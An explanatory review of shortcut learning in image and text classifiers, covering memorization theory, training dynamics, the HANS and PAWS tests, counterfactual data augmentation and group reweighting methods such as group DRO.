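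‖*w*‖² = *w*²_core + *w*²_spu + ‖*w*_noise‖².

With many noise inputs, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to *w*_noise, which changes its score but hardly affects any other. Each memorized example increases the norm, so the solution with the smallest norm tends to memorize few examples.

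The researchers compared classifiers that use only one of the two features. If the spurious feature is precise and the core feature is noisy, then with high probability some classifier that uses the shortcut satisfies

‖*w*‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ *n*_min/σ²_noise,

while every classifier that uses the core feature satisfies

‖*w*‖² ≥ γ₃ *n*/σ²_noise.

Here *n*_min is the number of counterexamples, *n* is the number of training examples, σ²_noise is roughly the squared length of a noise vector, and the γs are constants. The penalty for using the shortcut depends on the number of counterexamples, while the penalty for using the core feature depends on the size of the whole dataset, because a noisy core feature fails on a fixed share of all examples.

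Which feature gives the classifier with the smaller norm depends on how many exceptions each feature has. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and have a squared length of 4. The core and spurious features are each +1 or −1, and the core feature has the wrong sign in 10% of the examples, perhaps because the bird is blurred. A classifier that gives one feature a weight of 1 scores +1 on every example where that feature is right and −1 on every exception. Adding half of an exception's noise vector to the weights, with the sign of its label, raises its score by 0.5 × 4 = 2, to +1, and the squared norm by 0.5² × 4 = 1. Once every exception scores +1, the total squared norm is 1 plus the number of exceptions.

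| Minority fraction | Squared norm, shortcut | Squared norm, core feature | Cheaper option |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | 11 | 101 | Shortcut |
| 5% | 51 | 101 | Shortcut |
| 10% | 101 | 101 | Equal |
| 20% | 201 | 101 | Core feature |
| 50% | 501 | 101 | Core feature |

The preferred feature switches when counterexamples make up 10% of the data, which is the error rate of the core feature. Fine-tuning the weights lowers both totals but doesn't change which is smaller. If the classifier may use both features, the solution with the smallest norm gives more weight to the one with fewer exceptions. When counterexamples make up less than 10% of the data, it therefore misclassifies new ones even if the bird is perfectly clear. Ten times as much data of the same kind would raise both totals about tenfold and leave the switch at 10%, so the share of counterexamples matters in this model, not their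 number. This is also why Sagawa and colleagues could improve large models by discarding majority examples.

The formal theorem covers only cases where counterexamples are very rare, making up at most one in 2,001 training examples, a hundredth of their share in Waterbirds. In these cases, sufficiently large models have a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. The theorem proves that memorization can preserve a shortcut, but it doesn't predict the share of counterexamples at which a measured dose-response curve will bend.

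### When the core feature is perfect

If the core feature in the example above had no errors, using it would give a squared norm of 1, and using the shortcut could never give a smaller one. This is a serious problem for the account, because the core feature determines the label in many real tasks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out that networks use backgrounds even when an object's shape is fully informative. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a noisier core feature need not always hold.

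Nagarajan and colleagues offer an explanation that applies even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. A real core feature, such as the shape of a digit, consists of many numbers, and they found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples by shape. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more difficult cases. Classifying a few counterexamples by shape therefore takes much smaller weights than classifying the whole dataset that way, an imbalance they call geometric skew. The solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for the majority and just enough of the core feature to get the counterexamples right.

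Let *q* be the norm needed to fit the counterexamples with the core feature alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data that way. For a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1, they proved that its weight in the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest norm, satisfies

1 − 2√*q* ≤ *w*_spu ≤ 1/*q* − 1.

If *q* is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Changing the background then shifts the score by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the prediction for an example with the minimum score of 1. If *q* is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Fewer counterexamples mean a smaller *q*, so the result links the minority fraction to reliance on the shortcut even when the core feature has no noise. For intermediate values of *q*, the bounds are too wide to be informative.

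According to Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, a model can fail this way even with fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, including about 100 counterexamples. The core feature predicted the label perfectly, but the spurious feature was ten times larger, so the model needed only a small weight to use it. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples and 30% on new counterexamples. Its 298 noise inputs were enough to fit the 100 or so counterexamples in the training data.

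Puli and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because ordinary training tends to maximize the smallest margin across the training examples, where an example's margin is its score multiplied by its label. In their linear setting, a classifier with exactly the same margin on every example would have to use only the core feature. On this account, the cause is the training objective rather than model size, although the model still had to fit the noise to get the counterexamples right.

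### What happens during training

Memorization and norms concern the solution that training eventually reaches, but a network may also use the shortcut because it has not trained for long enough. Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a statistical skew. They isolated it by duplicating majority examples until these outnumbered the minority examples ten to one. The duplicates don't change which classifier has the smallest norm, but they made networks depend more on the spurious feature, both on a two-class version of MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

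The logistic loss explains how the shortcut arises. An example with margin γ influences the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + *e*^γ). At the start, every margin is near zero, so every example's influence is near 0.5. Majority examples push the spurious weight up and counterexamples push it down. If *m* is the minority fraction, the first update to this weight is therefore proportional to (1 − *m*) − *m* = 1 − 2*m*, which is the correlation coefficient between label and spurious feature in the balanced two-class case. As the network learns the shortcut, the margins of the majority examples grow and their influence shrinks.

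If the network uses only the shortcut, majority examples have margin γ and counterexamples have margin −γ. The opposing influences on the spurious weight balance when

(1 − *m*)/(1 + *e*^γ) = *m*/(1 + *e*^−γ), which gives γ = ln[(1 − *m*)/*m*].

At *m* = 5%, γ is 2.94. The influence of each majority example has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, while that of each counterexample has risen to 0.95. Both kinds of example still favor the core feature, but their average influence on it is only 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start. At *m* = 0.5%, the average is about 0.01. If the network also memorizes the counterexamples, most of this influence disappears.

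LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, derive the same balance in an idealized model of a single neuron, where the core feature grows about five times more slowly at a minority fraction of 0.5% than at 5%. Their main proof concerns a two-layer network. The core feature is whether two inputs differ, and the shortcut is a single input. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, and the large margins on majority examples then suppress the core feature. If the minority fraction shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on counterexamples approaches zero, even after enough training steps for the network to have learned the core feature had there been no shortcut.

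Their network receives fresh examples at every step, so it has nothing to memorize, much like an agent that never plays the same game level twice. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut for a long time without memorizing examples. In simulations with larger minority fractions, the network eventually classified both groups correctly but still retained the spurious feature, in different neurons from those that had learned the core feature.

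Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, also trained networks on unlimited fresh data. As the correlation strengthened, the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed up to a threshold, then rose sharply. Even at 99% correlation, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When both features were made up of simpler parts, the network learned them at the same time instead of one before the other. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), progress on majority examples always slows from the start, while progress on minority examples can accelerate if the shortcut is strong.

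Slow learning fits the earlier contrast between Colored MNIST and Dominoes better than memorization does. The Dominoes network trained for much longer, so it had more opportunity to memorize the counterexamples, yet it learned the core feature and the Colored MNIST network did not.

### Evidence from real networks

Networks trained on real images do memorize. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on new examples from the same groups. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for a training image would change if that image had been left out of training. The estimated changes were larger for minority images, as expected if the network had memorized them.

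Memorization can be far from complete, however. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give these accuracies for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

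Accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points from training to test in the minority groups and by about 1 point or less in the others, which suggests some memorization. But the network misclassified 52% of the landbirds on water in training and 64% in testing, so most of its failure on this group came from not fitting the counterexamples. You et al. also disabled up to three of the network's channels, the filters that detect patterns in an image. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points in a minority group but by no more than about 2 points in a majority group. They conclude that a few channels account for much of the memorization.

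Larger models do not generally do worse on minority groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of image and text models under ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, and larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on CelebA or for models trained from random weights. These results do not contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose larger models did worse under reweighted training.

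*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of model size also depends on how researchers balance the classes. The study fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points among those that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which training error reached zero, which the memorization account would not suggest. With unsuitable balancing or none, increasing model size brought no improvement or reduced accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

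A larger model may have higher worst-group accuracy because it is better at the task, not because it relies less on the shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger or better-pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two did not change. On the same dataset, the text model BERT did not reach zero training error at any size LaBonte and colleagues tried, so it cannot have memorized all the exceptions.

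## How many counterexamples does a text classifier need?

On Colored MNIST, an image network did not learn from counterexamples that made up 0.5% of its training data. Language models sometimes learn from a much smaller share. Most of the evidence comes from MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset for natural language inference. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. If the hypothesis follows from the premise, the relation is called entailment.

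Besides negation words, MultiNLI has a second spurious feature, word overlap between the two sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually "entailment". This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

### Word overlap and the HANS test

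In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS to detect this shortcut. Its 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, cover three versions of the rule. Under the word-overlap version, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence version, it entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent version, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

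McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but in most cases they scored below 10% when it did not. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped the subject and object. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so sentence difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models failed mostly on one kind.

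McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it in the MultiNLI training set of 392,702 pairs. The counterexamples are 0.07% of the data but 11% of the pairs to which the rule applies. The 11% figure is the better one to compare with Waterbirds, where every image has a background. Few sentence pairs overlap completely, and the others give no direct evidence for or against the rule.

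The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they seem. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut, based on negation, while keeping the first.

HANS may also exaggerate how much a model relies on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared models' accuracy on non-entailment pairs from HANS and from MultiNLI, using only MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appeared in the premise. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI. The large version of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS uses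 constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a model may fail because it has not learned how they work. But the MultiNLI pairs may be too easy, since many probably contain the negation cue. The models' true reliance on word overlap is probably somewhere between what the two results suggest.

They also argue that word overlap is a different kind of feature from a background. Changing the director's name in a film review should not change whether the review is judged positive, so a good model can ignore the name. But replacing an overlapping word in a hypothesis usually does change the right answer. A good model has to use overlap together with word order, so it should not be trained to ignore overlap altogether.

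### Removing the counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why some pretrained models nevertheless do fairly well on HANS. They found 727 non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, about 0.2% of the data. This is more than McCoy and colleagues counted, presumably because the matching rules differed. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs with five random seeds, both on MultiNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs described below.

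| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The HANS figures average accuracy over pairs where the shortcut works and pairs where it fails. If a model gets almost all of the first kind right, a score of 62.5% means it gets about a quarter of the counterexamples right, and 77.1% means a little over half.

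Tu and colleagues tested whether the models had learned from the counterexamples by removing non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models ended up near chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but not to have removed the need for them.

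The models reached chance when Tu and colleagues had removed what they call "6.4% counterexamples". The caption of their chart refers to a fraction of the training data, which would be about 25,000 pairs. The figure can't mean 6.4% of the 727 pairs, which would be only 47. Most of the 25,000 would have incomplete overlap, so pairs that only partly contradict the shortcut may also provide useful evidence. The experiment does not show how much of the accuracy depends on the 727.

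A model's accuracy also varied across the three parts of HANS. BERT-base scored 75.8% on word overlap, 59.1% on the constituent rule and 52.7% on the subsequence rule. Of the 727 counterexamples, 85% are word-overlap cases. We would expect this pattern if each version of the shortcut needs its own counterexamples, though the sentences in the three parts may also differ in difficulty.

BERT took longer to learn the counterexamples than the rest of the data. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind rose and then held steady, so BERT had not merely memorized the counterexamples. If training stops when average accuracy levels off, the model will not yet have learned much from them.

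Results on HANS also depend heavily on the training set-up. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) report in *Generalization in NLI* that published scores for BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. They got 54% with one software implementation and 69%, averaged over 16 runs, with another. Versions of BERT with 4 million to 42 million parameters stayed within about two points of chance, while RoBERTa-large reached 82%. The training data were the same throughout, so the number of counterexamples needed depends on the model and its implementation as well as the dataset.

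### Why 247 counterexamples do not suffice for PAWS

In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The spurious feature is again word overlap, because two questions with exactly the same words usually have the same meaning. PAWS tests models on the exceptions, such as the pair "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

Tu and colleagues found 247 such exceptions among the 364,000 training pairs, or 0.07%. These were too few, since no model in the table scored above 43% on PAWS, and pretraining helped little or not at all.

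The paraphrase training data has about a third as many counterexamples as MultiNLI, and they are harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues trained models on 11,990 examples from each test. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and reached only about 90% with the full set. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. They are also altered versions of real questions, while all HANS sentences come from a few templates, so a model can learn HANS by recognizing a small number of patterns.

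The counterexamples in QQP were still somewhat useful. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with related datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered it to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI, one of the related datasets, lowered it no further than removing the random pairs did. The related datasets apparently helped the model make better use of QQP's own counterexamples.

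### Adding counterexamples

Removal experiments show that counterexamples matter, but not how many are enough. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of the original set's size. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that a model with no access to word order still failed where order was essential. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose only slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, and two of the four models lost accuracy there.

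The new pairs used the same templates as the test, so the models could have memorized the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT did well on some of them, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably". But when the training data included passive sentences that don't imply the hypothesis and left out those that do, BERT got every sentence of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

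Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added far fewer examples in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each original sentence, as the premise, with its altered version, as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each number. The table compares its accuracy on parts of HANS with that of BERT trained without the added pairs.

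| HANS cases | No additions | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Shortcut gives the wrong answer* | | | | |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence cases | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent cases | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
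| *Shortcut gives the right answer* | | | | |
| All word-overlap cases | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| All subsequence cases | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| All constituent cases | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

The small set of 101 pairs did not teach BERT that subjects and objects are not interchangeable, but the medium set of 405, about 0.1% of MultiNLI, taught it completely. We can estimate the share of counterexamples among the pairs to which the shortcut applies by using McCoy and colleagues' counts and treating every added pair as fully overlapping. That share rises from 11% to 14% with the small set, 24% with the medium set and 41% with the large set. A tiny addition to the dataset can therefore substantially change the evidence about a shortcut.

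BERT also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, such as relative clauses. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT had learned the relevant grammar in pretraining but did not apply it to inference until the added pairs showed that word order mattered. They think BERT may lack the necessary knowledge of passives and so would need many more examples.

Transfer to the other two heuristics was weaker than it appears in the top half of the table, because BERT also became more likely to answer "not entailment" when the shortcut was right. Averaged over cases where the shortcut was right and cases where it was wrong, accuracy with the largest set rose from 62% to 75% on word overlap, but only from 52% to 54% on subsequences and from 56% to about 58% on constituents. On passives, average accuracy fell from about 50% to 40%. Accuracy on all of HANS rose from 57%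 to 62%.

The kind of counterexample mattered as much as the number. Pairing the altered sentence with the sentence it came from raised BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap counterexamples from 28% to 73%. Pairing it with the original MultiNLI premise instead raised accuracy only to 44%, with 1,215 such pairs. Turning active sentences into passive ones also helped less, and shuffling the words and assigning random labels did not reliably help.

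### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A few counterexamples can also be useful after ordinary training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, first train a model on the original data, then continue training it on a small number of examples from a difficult test, and finally measure its accuracy on new examples from both. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Accuracy on the difficult test rises to about the original level. The training data probably lacked variety.
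- Accuracy changes on neither test. The model itself is probably unable to handle the difficult examples.
- Accuracy on the original test falls. The two datasets may conflict in some way, for instance because one has a shortcut that the other lacks.

Most of the difficult tests they used came from Naik and colleagues (2018). One test appended "and false is not true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which adds negation words without changing the right answer. ESIM, a model without BERT's pretraining, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap, and it kept its accuracy on the original data. The same number of examples closed the gap on a test that appended "and true is true" to reduce word overlap. But further training did not help much with spelling errors.

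A model can improve quickly on a test without learning the intended skill. After 100 examples, ESIM closed the entire gap on a test of numerical reasoning, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. It had most likely replaced one shortcut with another. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of the numerical test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral".

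The 100 examples amount to less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's size, but this is not a minority fraction. The additional training used only examples from the difficult test, so they were not mixed with hundreds of thousands of others in the same epoch.

### Easier features need fewer counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how easily it can detect each feature. They use the term "extractability" for this ease and measure it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The calculation involves training a classifier on successively larger blocks of data and using it to predict the next block. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, its predictions are good and few corrections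 are necessary, so the MDL is low. The relative extractability of the core feature is

MDL(spurious feature)/MDL(core feature),

which is high when the core feature is comparatively easy to detect.

In their first experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the sequences. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, 0.1% was enough to eliminate the errors. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

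They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of core and spurious features. In one, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun before the verb. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, so the lowest nonzero rate amounted to about two counterexamples. For each combination, they found the lowest rate at which the model was almost perfect, with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.99. That rate fell as the core feature became easier to extract relative to the spurious one, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

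Some models used the core feature without any counterexamples because it was easier to detect than the spurious one. This qualifies Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models need counterexamples, which may be true of HANS only because word order is harder for BERT to use than word overlap. BERT and T5 could learn all 20 core features without a competing shortcut, so their failures were not due to a lack of ability. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. They did not change a feature's extractability to see whether the required rate of counterexamples would change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests the same relation in models trained on rewards.

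More pretraining also tends to reduce the number of counterexamples a classifier needs. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the standard RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", competed with a superficial one, such as the presence of the word "the". Counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data. RoBERTa-base needed few or none, while models with less pretraining generally needed more. The models with little pretraining could already recognize the grammatical features but still preferred the superficial ones. Learning to prefer the grammatical features took much more text than learning to recognize them.

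### Counterfactual pairs and their side effects

Counterfactually augmented data consists of existing examples with small edits that change the correct label. The unedited text in each example cannot explain the new label. Min and colleagues' swapped sentences follow a similar principle.

Training on counterexamples can make a model worse at its original task. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*, a 2021 paper on judging whether a statement follows from a table, further training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved a RoBERTa model on counterfactual tests but lowered its accuracy on the original ones.

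*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) offers a remedy for shortcut learning on SNLI, an inference dataset of about 550,000 training pairs based on image captions. A model called ELECTRA-Small got 61.6% right on SNLI after training on only the hypotheses, without the premises, because some phrases predict the label. For example, all 1,784 training hypotheses with the phrase "nobody is" are labeled "contradiction", so the original data contain no counterexamples for phrases like this one.

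Román Jaimes used the language model GPT-5 mini to write the counterexamples. The model changed each premise just enough to change the label and left the hypothesis as it was, and two language models had to approve each result. The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which a classifier labels both the original and the edited version correctly. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis must score zero, because it gives both versions the same label.

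| Training | Original test | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on the counterfactual set | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with original examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The counterfactual set contained 14,631 edited examples and their originals. In the mixed version, Román Jaimes added an equal number of SNLI examples, randomly resampled each epoch. This avoided most of the loss on the original test without reducing the gain in consistency. As the counterfactual set grew, consistency rose quickly, then levelled off at around 81%, so more data of the same kind would probably have added little. But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the classifier may partly have learned how GPT-5 mini edits sentences.

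A second objection is that the added examples can introduce new shortcuts, as McCoy and colleagues' passive sentences did. Editing only the premise prevents this for phrases in the hypothesis, because each phrase then appears equally often with two conflicting labels. However, new patterns in the edited premises can still become shortcuts.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Counterexamples are also of little use against a correlation that the model does not rely on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts and checks whether the classifier relies on them. A language model proposes patterns in the text and writes a short program to detect each one. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction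 changes. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the right answer.

On MultiNLI, the method identified the already known patterns of word overlap and negation. Of the ten patterns it selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with its label (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model used it. The strength of a correlation in the data therefore does not reliably show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

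The contrast was greater for sentiment classification, where the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 strongly correlated patterns in two datasets, and BERT relied on none of them. Rebalancing the training data for one dataset to weaken these correlations left accuracy almost unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that words expressing sentiment correlate with the label because the task is to detect sentiment. This experiment used one model and one random seed.

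The toxicity experiments used CivilComments, where comments that mention certain demographic groups are more often toxic. The method found patterns for six of the eight labeled identities without using the identity labels, and BERT and RoBERTa both relied on these patterns. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS (74.5% vs. 52.4%). More pretraining can help a model learn how word order affects meaning, but it does not seem to weaken the association between identity and toxicity. The study did not vary the share of counterexamples in CivilComments, so it cannot show how many non-toxic comments about these groups would be enough.

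## Can giving counterexamples more weight replace collecting more of them?

The minority fraction mixes together the share of counterexamples in the training data, their number and their variety. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, which make up 5% of its training data. Training on 19 copies of each would raise the share to about 50% without adding any new ones. Adding thousands of photographs of the same gull in the same forest would raise the share and the number but add little variety.

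Researchers can raise the share of counterexamples without collecting more, either by giving them more weight or by discarding examples that fit the correlation. Both methods improve worst-group accuracy on most standard benchmarks, although by less than the usual comparisons suggest. But in an experiment that separately varied the share of counterexamples and the number of distinct ones, increasing the number helped more.

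### Equal weight for every group

Group reweighting divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues minimize

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)/*p*_g,

where *p*_g is the share of the group that example *i* belongs to. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 56/4,795 = 1.17% of the Waterbirds training set, so each has a weight of 4,795/56 = 85.6.

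| Group | Images | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.37 | 4,795 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.1 | 4,795 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 85.6 | 4,795 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 4.54 | 4,795 |

The counterexamples now carry half the total weight, so the effective minority fraction is 50%. But a quarter of the loss depends on just 56 images. If losses vary equally within every group, the weighted average loss is about as noisy as a plain average over 650 images divided equally among the groups.

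Subsampling instead discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, which is less than 5% of the original set. The minority fraction again becomes 50%, but the number of counterexamples falls from 240 to 112. If that number mattered most, subsampling should do worse than reweighting.

### Group DRO

Equal totals are not always the best choice, because a small group may be easy to classify and a large one difficult. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training in order to minimize the highest average loss of any group. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019 works as follows:

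1. Give every group the same weight *q*_g, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and calculate the loss ℓ.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the network's parameters θ by −η_θ *q*_g ∇ℓ, where η_θ is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

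Suppose η_q is 0.1 and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups. Each time the algorithm has drawn once from every group, the weight of waterbirds on land grows by a factor of *e*^0.19 = 1.21 relative to the others. After ten such rounds with unchanged losses, their share of the total weight has risen from 25% to 69%. As the network gets better at classifying these birds, their loss falls and their weight grows more slowly.

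Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. They also show that this can fail for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. In their example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. On MultiNLI, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, while reweighting had 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training.

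Group DRO needs stronger regularization to work well on large networks. With standard settings, the networks correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Every group's loss was close to zero, so shifting weight between groups had little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried much stronger weight decay (10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) and, separately, stopping after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

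| Dataset | Restriction | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | One epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
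| CelebA | One epoch | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Under either restriction, a network could no longer fit every example. Ordinary training misclassified most of the worst group, while group DRO classified most of it correctly. Group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds under standard settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under those settings.

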